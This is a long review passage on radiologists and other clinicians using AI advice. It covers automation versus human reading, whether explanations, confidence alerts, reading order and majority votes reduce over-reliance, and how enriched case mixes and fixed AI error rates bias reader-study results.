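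This is weak evidence that feedback helps, since the studies differed in many other ways and none varied feedback experimentally. Still, it makes the poor average result less surprising, because someone who never learns when the AI was wrong has no good way to tell when to ignore it. Radiologists often get little feedback in their ordinary work either, so a version of the experiment with immediate feedback might overstate what they would learn on the job.

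### Assigning each image to the AI or a person

If people combine evidence badly, another option is to divide the cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to estimate the best division. Depending on the AI's probability for a case, it could go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with the AI's advice.

When CheXpert predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, its advice made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate. When its predictions were uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but its advice made them less accurate. A radiologist with AI advice was therefore the best choice in few cases.

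The right division also depends on how costly mistakes are. The researchers put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10. From the radiologists' own decisions, they inferred that a false alarm typically counted about half as much as a missed condition. For airspace opacity, the results were:

- If a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything.
- If a missed case is very costly, people should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the advice.
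- If radiologists were perfect reasoners, they should see the advice far more often. Even at $10,000 per missed case, though, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would only agree with it.

Compared with giving every case to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate division would make fewer costly mistakes and save about $5 per case.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) describes a related proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This relies on the finding that advice helps unsure readers, but that finding may partly reflect regression to the mean, as explained above.

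The researchers calculated these divisions from data they had already collected, and nobody in the experiment worked under them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky went further in their fact-checking study. They first measured how often people were right after seeing each AI probability *x*. If the AI is well calibrated, its own decision is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule automates a case whenever that probability is higher than people's accuracy after seeing *x*. For example, if the AI is 95% sure that a statement is true, and people who see this are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide.

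They then tested five policies in a second experiment, and each policy's accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and showed people the AI's probability in the remaining cases, but hiding the probability worked about as well. When people had to make every decision, however, showing them the advice clearly helped. This matters in medicine, where a person usually has to make the final decision.

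Dividing the work between people and AI also helps less as AI improves. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, people would still get some of the statements, but dividing the work would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019, so a similar estimate for chest radiographs with a newer model might leave much less for radiologists to do.

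Other researchers have tried more flexible rules. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, account for people answering differently depending on how they see the advice. Their method can also adjust without retraining when a specialist's time becomes more expensive. On Agarwal and colleagues' radiology data, among others, it did about as well as the alternatives or better. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, keep the person in charge of every case but use each expert's habits to decide when advice is likely to do harm and should be withheld. Their evidence comes from simulations, and real clinicians may misread the absence of advice, as those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

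### Objections to dividing the work

There is little direct evidence that a fixed division of work between people and AI helps. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than the better of the two alone (g = +0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87.

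Agarwal and colleagues also considered one condition at a time, while a radiologist checks a radiograph for many. If the AI assigns a very low probability to airspace opacity but an intermediate one to a heart abnormality, a radiologist still has to open the image, so the savings would be smaller than calculated. Radiologists who know that they only get the difficult cases may also read them differently, for example by expecting disease more often.

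Confident mistakes are a more serious worry. If a well-calibrated AI gives 1,000 patients a 3% chance of a condition, about 30 of them have it, and under automation no radiologist would look at their images. Radiologists would also miss some of these 30 cases and raise false alarms among the other 970 patients, so automation may still be better on average. But that depends on the AI staying well calibrated at a hospital whose patients and equipment differ from those it was trained on.

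A hospital could ask a person to check the AI's decisions, but this brings back some of the original problem. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose how much to delegate and how carefully to check. In their main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker delegates a task, catches a share *c* of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the chance of success is:

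0.65 + 0.35 × c × 0.75

Delegating is then more accurate than working alone only if the worker catches more than 38% of the errors. Checking takes effort, however, and a worker who is little affected by mistakes may sensibly check less than the institution would like. Small differences in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all. The model involves no bias or misplaced trust, so better calibration would not solve this problem, though different incentives might. If a rule assigns cases automatically, the worker no longer chooses whether to delegate but still chooses how carefully to check.

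Someone also has to be responsible for the result. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) points out that two large breast screening trials support using AI to replace part of the human reading, but a radiologist remained accountable throughout both. The trials are therefore not evidence for letting an AI system report images entirely alone.

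## Do explanations, confidence scores and the order of reading change the effect?

Explanations, confidence scores and the order of reading do change the effect, but mostly by changing how often readers follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong. A good remedy for over-reliance should make readers reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Majority votes among pathologists come closest to this, but they require at least three readers per image. Asking readers to answer before they see the AI's output may protect them a little from its mistakes, but it probably also reduces the benefit when the AI is right. Written explanations alone seem to increase over-reliance, and adding a heatmap seems to undo that increase. There is no good evidence yet that marked regions, comparison images or warnings protect readers from wrong advice.

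### Marked regions

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested whether marking the suspicious area on an X-ray helps doctors who receive correct advice. As in the group's 2021 experiment, radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine read eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, but this time every suggestion was correct. Only some suggestions came with marks on the X-ray. The researchers analysed the answers of 222 doctors on six of the cases, leaving out a normal X-ray, which had nothing to mark, and one that lost its marks through a technical fault.

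The marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency medicine doctors by 5.7% (p = 0.042), which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.120), though the marks seemed to help them a lot on the hardest case.

The benefit may be smaller than these averages suggest when advice is labeled as AI. The researchers told doctors that the advice came either from an AI system or from a radiologist. In their model, marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 for advice labeled as human and by about 1.3 for advice labeled as AI (2.30 × 0.57), but the difference between the labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.139).

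A doctor who accepted every suggestion in this experiment would have scored 100%. Anything that made doctors more willing to follow advice would therefore have looked like an improvement, even if it made them worse at judging the advice.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues included wrong advice in a similar experiment in 2024. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the results. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each looked at eight chest X-rays, first without advice and then with a diagnosis from a simulated AI system. The diagnosis was right in three quarters of cases. It came with either a box around the abnormality or similar images from earlier patients. The physicians' final accuracy was:

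| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar images | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians were more accurate with boxes than with similar images when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Even if both differences are real, boxes lead to higher average accuracy than similar images whenever the AI is right in more than a quarter of cases. But no group saw a diagnosis without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the boxes raised accuracy or the similar images lowered it.

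The researchers also measured *simple trust*, which combines whether a physician agreed with the advice and how quickly. Quick agreement counts as more simple trust than slow agreement, and quick disagreement counts as very little. The researchers describe the measure as roughly "reliance without verification", because quick agreement leaves little time for checking. Physicians showed more simple trust with boxes than with similar images, even when the advice was wrong.

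That is worrying, but quick agreement isn't necessarily careless. Inspecting one marked area takes less time than comparing an X-ray with several others, so a physician could be faster and still check the area properly. Accuracy also did not clearly fall with the extra trust in wrong advice.

Radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, a 2024 paper in which they looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% when the AI explained its output with heatmaps and 79.1% when it did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply a specificity of about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. Perhaps the heatmaps helped radiologists see that the AI had flagged something harmless,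 but the averages can't confirm this because they combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

A mark on the image lets the reader check for only some kinds of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of how doctors judge the spread of cancer on scans, found in interviews that one type of explanation let readers verify individual lesions but not how the AI had got from the lesions to a cancer stage.

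### Written explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared AI advice that came with a written explanation, a heatmap, both or neither. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each condition. For every X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present.

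The researchers used their own model, which had learned from real radiology reports how to write explanations, and chose X-rays so that it was right in 70% of cases. They told participants that each condition used a different AI system, so that an opinion formed in one condition would not carry over to the next, but the same classifier made all the predictions.

Over all cases, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They also agreed with the AI more often when its advice came with only a written explanation (67.3% of cases) than with the other types of explanation (63.8% on average). Lay people judging skin photographs also followed wrong advice more often when it came with a text.

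An explanation can be faulty even when the diagnosis is right. For example, an AI system might correctly report pneumonia but describe it in the wrong lung. The reverse is possible too, since a text can accurately describe a white patch and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Three radiologists therefore rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. The researchers split the explanations into a better and a worse half and named the four combinations:

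| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the AI's diagnosis (the "convincing" and "revealing" cases). In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a heatmap combined than with no explanation. In the other two cases, explanations tended to reduce accuracy, by 4.9 points with heatmaps alone and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop could be chance (p = 0.06).

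Flaws in text explanations affected participants less than flaws in heatmaps. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with a text than with a heatmap, because they tended to accept the diagnosis despite the flaws in the text. This tendency made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, as they were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis if it came with a fairly accurate text than if it came with no explanation.

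A doctor can't know which of the four cells a case belongs to. If explanations were reliably worse when the diagnosis was wrong, doctors could treat a poor explanation as a warning. Kayser and colleagues deliberately included the full range of explanation quality, so mismatches may have been more common in their experiment than in normal use.

If a hospital shows written explanations, adding a heatmap seems sensible. But there is less reason to prefer the combination to the AI's diagnosis alone, because average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two and participants took longer per X-ray with the combination (43.1 seconds compared with 36.0).

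*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for checking AI output instead of explaining it, cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system that explained its predictions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations protect them from AI errors. Kayser and colleagues' participants ranked written explanations best on average and heatmaps worst, and they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with texts. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians preferred a box combined with a written report, but half of them trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested. A review, *How Explainable Artificial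 Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, though higher trust is only an improvement if the AI is reliable.

Newer vision-language models can write out their reasoning at length, which seems to save radiologists time. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists saved much more time when the model gave them its full reasoning and a draft report than when it gave them only a list of findings, which left them to find and describe each one themselves. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists' average self-reported time to read a CT scan and write the report fell from 26 to 13 minutes.

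Both studies also asked radiologists whether the AI had biased them toward incorrect conclusions. Someone who has been misled usually doesn't know it, so favorable answers are weak evidence that over-reliance was rare.

Explanations also can't help people who don't look at them. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) let pathologists click on any AI suggestion to see a heatmap, a confidence level and similar examples. On average, the pathologists clicked on only 14.5% of suggestions, and 14 of the 29 who used the AI never clicked on any.

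### Comparison images

Retrieved images give the reader something to check the diagnosis against. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of it. The idea is that a physician who sees four typical cases of pneumothorax will notice if the new X-ray looks different.

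The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays and chose among 14 possible answers. They read three X-rays with each form of help and three with none. The AI was a neural network from 2017, and the researchers picked X-rays so that it was right on two thirds of them. The last column combines the two results in that proportion:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All cases (calculated) |
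|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

In cases where the AI was right, Solomon and colleagues report an accuracy of 70% with example images, which they label "overall" accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis itself. Adding the examples raised accuracy by only five points, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

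When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate with its advice as without it. The researchers conclude that physicians fell back on their own expertise. That may be true, but physicians were right in only 24% of these cases without AI, so there were few right answers that bad advice could change. The same was true of the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin study.

The researchers see the most promise for unsure physicians. About 30% of low-confidence answers were right with example images, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with heatmaps. But each condition had only about 207 answers in total. Physicians also rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the low-confidence answers in each condition may come from different kinds of cases.

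The example images did slightly better than heatmaps here, but similar images did worse than boxes in Prinster and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible, since a simulated box around the abnormality is probably easier to use than a heatmap from a 2017 network. In both experiments, the images illustrated only the diagnosis that the AI suggested. Examples of the next most likely diagnoses might make the AI's mistakes easier to spot.

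### Answering before seeing the advice

A reader who has already decided on an answer might judge the advice more critically. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by showing the AI's output to 11 veterinary radiologists immediately and to another eight only after they had answered. The table gives their final accuracy on the findings that radiologists are least likely to disagree about:

| | AI shown immediately | AI shown after a first answer |
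|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to have raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, answering first would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right on fewer than two thirds of findings. This AI was right on 94%, so its readers would do slightly better by seeing the advice immediately. With so few radiologists, though, both differences could be due to chance.

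The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They therefore kept most of their mistakes as well as most of their right answers. They also found the AI less useful.

The radiologists who had answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Disagreement is a good reason to look again, and committing to an answer may make people less inclined to do so. Answering first did not slow them down, as both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average.

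The order mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it in 67% of cases if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they gave their own answer before seeing it. For other findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists checked the urgent findings carefully in either order.

Earlier experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues review, also gave mixed results. One found that people accepted wrong advice less often if they answered before seeing it, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and a third found no effect. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, the order made almost no difference to lay people's final accuracy. In other studies, making people wait for the advice or ask for it reduced their reliance on AI but took more time.

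Some clinicians look at an image before the AI's advice without being told to. Eight of the 29 pathologists in Gu and colleagues' study kept the AI's marks off most of the time and turned them on briefly for each image.

### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score could help readers judge when to be careful, but they may pay more attention to a flag beside it. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings to which the AI gave 55–59% confidence, but 48% of those at 60–65%, which carried a red flag. The evidence for the two sets was almost the same, so the flag probably caused much of the jump. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

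Prinster and colleagues varied the confidence that their simulated AI displayed. When its advice was right, non-radiologists benefited more from boxes than from similar images only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was lower. But the researchers also made the boxes less precise and the similar images less typical when confidence was low, so the results don't show the effect of the displayed confidence alone.

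Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) tried more explicit warnings in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*. One alert marked an X-ray as unlike the images in the model's training data. The examples looked like X-rays of children, which a model trained on X-rays of adults may misread.

The study of this alert recorded the reactions of only eight physicians. All four non-radiologists wanted it, but only one of the four radiologists did. Four participants said it made them disregard the AI's suggestion, and one radiologist found it a nuisance. The study was far too small to show whether ignoring the AI on an unusual image makes diagnoses more accurate, though the idea sounds sensible.

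The researchers then tested alerts for very high and very low confidence on 33 radiologists. Each radiologist judged nine X-rays with the alerts and nine without, rating their suspicion of pneumonia before and after seeing the AI's output. The alerts had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

This was a weak test of such alerts. The confidence figure was on the screen in both conditions, so the alerts only drew attention to it. The radiologists' first answers were already right in seven out of eight relevant cases, which left little to improve. In each set, the AI was right on one of two high-confidence cases and one of two low-confidence cases. Since it was no more accurate when its confidence was high, readers who trusted the alerts could not have gained from them on average.

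Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a newer display for mammograms that researchers presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. It sorts the AI's predictions into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, in which it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. The results were:

| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
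|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with uncertainty zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The comparison with unassisted reading indicates that the researchers tested human readers, but Hall doesn't state how many. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies were needed.

The large gain in sensitivity doesn't establish that the display reduced over-reliance. The researchers found no significant difference in specificity or AUROC, so readers may just have become more willing to call a mammogram positive. The results also don't separate cases where the AI's advice was right from cases where it was wrong. The negative predictive value is the share of cases called negative that are healthy. Without AI, a third of the cases called negative were cancers, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

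Another drawback of advising readers to trust themselves when the AI is uncertain is that people often find those images difficult too. A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom measured an AI system's uncertainty on more than 40,000 breast cancer screening exams (RSNA, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*). Verboom says radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams that the AI was uncertain about (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). In *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026), pathologists disagreed more about the slides on which the model was uncertain.

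Withholding the AI's prediction is also risky. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians failed to give needed treatment more often when the AI made no prediction. Under the Dutch strategy, two radiologists read every uncertain exam, according to RSNA. On a difficult image, a second radiologist may be more useful than a warning.

### Several readers instead of one

Gu and colleagues tested whether combining several readers' answers reduces over-reliance on AI. They asked 32 pathologists, residents and medical students to find dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. Participants first worked alone and then, after a three-month break, with marks from a neural network. The researchers later grouped the answers at random and counted a cell as dividing if more than half of a group had reported it.

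| | One reader with AI | Majority of three readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 |
| Share of reported cells that were really dividing | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Share of dividing cells found | 81.7% | 84.3% |

Groups of three accepted more correct advice and rejected more incorrect advice than single readers. None of the other remedies clearly achieved both. Larger groups added little, and the share of correct reports reached 93.4% for groups of nine.

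Voting works because people make different mistakes, not because it makes individual readers better at judging the advice. A single reader gave up a right answer in 26.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong. If three readers did this independently, at least two of them would do so in about 17% of cases, which would give a relative self-reliance of 0.83.

The observed 0.964 is even higher, probably because the researchers measured it on different cases. For groups, they counted only cases that the majority had gotten right without AI. These tend to be easier than the cases a single reader gets right, some of them by luck. The share of correct reports, which rose by about eight percentage points, is a better measure of the benefit.

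The comparison also leaves out the pathologists' time, which triples with a vote of three. A hospital would want to know how much better a vote of three with AI is than one without it. The AI alone was correct on 96.1% of the cells it reported, a higher share than any of these groups.

The readers never met, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they discussed the images. A confident colleague might persuade the others to change their answers, which could raise or lower their accuracy.

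## How does the choice of images change the result?

Experiments on AI advice rarely use the mix of images found in everyday clinical practice. Researchers usually add diseased cases, and some decide in advance how often the AI will be wrong. These choices can make the same advice look more or less helpful. In one Swedish study, AI advice made radiologists clearly more accurate on mammograms from a group of women, half of whom had cancer. But other radiologists had read the same mammograms without AI during ordinary screening, and they had been almost as accurate as the radiologists with AI advice.

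### Why researchers add diseased cases

Serious disease is rare in most groups of patients. In a trial described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, doctors diagnosed lung cancer after only 0.6% of 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. At that rate, researchers would need more than 8,000 X-rays to include 50 cancers, and in a crossover design every reader would have to read them all twice. If the researchers use an *enriched* set, adding cancers until half of the cases are positive, they need only 100 X-rays.

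Enrichment saves a great deal of reading time, but it changes how far a reader should trust a positive AI call. The share of positive calls that are right, called the *positive predictive value*, is:

Positive predictive value = prevalence × sensitivity / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and it reads 1,000 radiographs:

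| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases called positive | 450 | 18 |
| Healthy cases called positive | 50 | 98 |
| Positive calls that are right | 90% | 16% |
| Diseased cases called negative | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy cases called negative | 450 | 882 |
| Negative calls that are right | 90% | 99.8% |

The AI makes 100 mistakes in each column. In the enriched set, 50 are missed cases and 50 are false alarms. At 2% prevalence, 2 are missed cases and 98 are false alarms. A reader who learned from the enriched set that the AI's positive calls are nearly always right would trust them far too much in a clinic.

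Real tools show the same pattern. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, tested an AI system on radiographs from a lung cancer screening trial. Its sensitivity for cancer was 94% and its specificity 83%, but only 3% of its positive calls were right. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* used 5,722 consecutive radiographs from primary care and found that 5.6% of positive calls were right. Brain bleeds are more common among emergency patients who have a head scan, so a larger share of those alerts are correct, but *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40–50% are false when the patients are unselected.

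### Do readers behave differently when disease is common?

The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity at every prevalence. This assumption is reasonable for software with a fixed threshold, at least if the added cases are typical, but people may adjust their threshold when prevalence changes.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% to 27%, though this could be due to chance.

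The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the six radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. But we would expect this pattern if people demand stronger evidence for something rare, which is usually sensible. As a result, a reader study may overestimate how many cancers radiologists find without AI, leaving fewer missed cancers for the AI to help them find.

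The Swedish study shows how enrichment can affect the measured benefit of AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from 2010–2013, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists read them in the Swedish manner, with two independent readings and a joint discussion of anything suspicious. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software. The researchers also had the original screening decisions. The last column is calculated from their counts:

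| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 98% | 79.8% |
| Enriched set, no AI | 81% | 67% | 74.1% |
| Enriched set, with AI | 75% | 86% | 80.5% |

Nobody told the three radiologists how many cancers to expect, but the researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed that there were many and became more willing to call a mammogram suspicious. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so its advice moved them back towards their usual caution about doing so. With the AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had previously found.

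In a standard comparison of the last two rows, the gain from AI would be 6.4 percentage points. Compared with the original screening, the gain is only 0.7 points. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting false alarms that the enriched set had caused. The comparison with the original screening is imperfect because the original radiologists were different people and could see the women's biopsy history and reported symptoms. That information may also have helped them avoid false alarms.

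There is less evidence of such an effect on chest radiographs. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists 30 chest radiographs, 15 of them abnormal, and varied how many abnormal images they told the radiologists to expect. The AUROC hardly changed. In one group it was 0.87 when the radiologists expected 15 abnormal images and 0.85 when they expected 22, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*. But the radiologists spent longer on each image when they expected more disease.

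The AUROC could stay the same even if radiologists became more willing to report disease. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, an experiment with 33 radiologists and 47 chest radiographs, reports that radiologists raised more false alarms when they expected more disease.

Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, found no consistent trend in another kind of image. They showed 13 trainee radiologists videos of the inside of the colon, half of which contained a polyp. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when told to expect them in 20% of videos, 86% when told 50%, and 75% when told 80%. All these experiments changed what people were told, not how often they saw disease. The lowest figure here, 20%, is also still far above the prevalence in screening.

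Laboratory experiments with lay people can test much lower target rates. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained a target, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. She also cites evidence that wrong computer marks do more harm when targets are rare. In her own experiments, untrained people used computer marks to search mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. They missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when the marks appeared only after they had searched the image themselves. The advantage of looking first may therefore be greater in screening than in a test enriched with cancers.

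Combining several people's answers does not necessarily remove this bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looked for blasts (immature blood cells) in image sets containing between 10% and 90% blasts. The effect of prevalence on individuals could carry over to their combined answer, because rarity shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

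### How often is the AI wrong?

Experimenters who want to study wrong advice need enough of it, so they often fix the share in advance:

| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the first ten cases | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) |

Sánchez objected that the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong unrealistically often, and this objection holds for some AI systems. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists confirmed 84.1% of an AI's positive calls for blood clots in the lungs and 97.2% of its negative calls. Since they diagnosed clots in about 12% of scans, they must have disagreed with the AI on only about 4% of scans. The AI's true error rate could be higher, because the radiologists may have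 accepted some of its mistakes.

Other products are wrong much more often. The nodule software tested on 5,722 primary care radiographs raised 943 false alarms, so it was wrong on about one radiograph in six, a similar rate to the adviser in Xu and colleagues' experiment. But nearly all of the software's mistakes were false alarms, whereas half of the 28 mistakes in Taib and colleagues' set were missed cancers.

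The share of wrong advice has a large effect on average accuracy. When 30% of the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment chose the right category in about 62% of cases. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had reacted the same way, they would have averaged about 77%.

The radiologists might have reacted differently, though, because visible mistakes can reduce trust. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compared two AI settings on chest radiographs. Experts found significantly more disease only with the setting tuned for specificity. The researchers suggest that the other setting marked so many places that experts relied on it less. Non-experts found more disease with both settings, perhaps because they were less able to recognise the false marks.

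Von Felten and colleagues cite research which found that favourable first impressions of an AI system increased over-reliance. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study may therefore have been unusually trusting, because the AI's first ten suggestions were correct.

An experiment in which the AI is often wrong will probably exaggerate the total harm that wrong advice does in a clinic, but it may understate the harm of each error. If an AI system is wrong only once in 50 cases, readers may stop looking for its mistakes, an effect that a test with eight or 12 images can't show.

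### Easy, subtle and disputed images

The difficulty of the images limits both the harm that wrong advice can do and the gain from right advice. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers without AI correctly classified only 21% of the healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked. False alarms therefore had little room to lower accuracy further, which made these images a poor test of the harm they cause.

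Researchers can make the effect of advice look larger by choosing images on which readers and the AI disagree. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the Singapore study by Goh and colleagues, reports that consultants agreed with the AI in 84.1% of about 2,000 readings. In the other 319, the AI was right 174 times and the consultant 145 times. If the consultants had adopted the AI's answer in half of these disagreements, regardless of who was right, their accuracy would have risen by 0.7 percentage points over all the readings, but by 4.5 points in a test of only the disputed ones. The AI's own accuracy would also have been much lower in that test, at 55%.

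The mix of diseased and healthy cases can determine whether AI advice appears to help or harm accuracy. In Rainey and colleagues' study of bone X-rays, students became 4.4 points more accurate overall with AI advice, but 3.4 points less accurate on the examinations that showed an abnormality.

Subtle images also make readers less sure of their first answer. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists who had flagged a mammogram as only mildly suspicious withdrew the flag in 30–48% of cases after seeing the AI's output. They hardly ever did so when they had been almost certain of cancer. The first reader withdrew 29% of flags on mammograms with distorted breast tissue, a subtle sign, compared with 8% on those with calcifications, which are easier to recognise.

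The researchers report that the AI misled readers more often about subtle signs, but their counts don't clearly support this. Most of the flags that readers withdrew on distorted tissue were false alarms. Together, the two readers wrongly withdrew their flags from about 5% of the flagged mammograms with distortion (10 of 202) and about 6% of those with calcifications (12 of 215). But if a smaller share of the distortions were cancers, the readers withdrew their flags from a larger share of the cancers with distortion.

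Difficulty also depends on which diseased cases count. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT and then looked for them on the matching chest X-rays. Only 55.4% were visible. The study calculated the tools' sensitivity for the visible ones, which is fair if the question is how well they read an X-ray. But a patient with a negative result needs to know what share of all abnormalities a tool finds. A tool that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would find only about 44% of the total.

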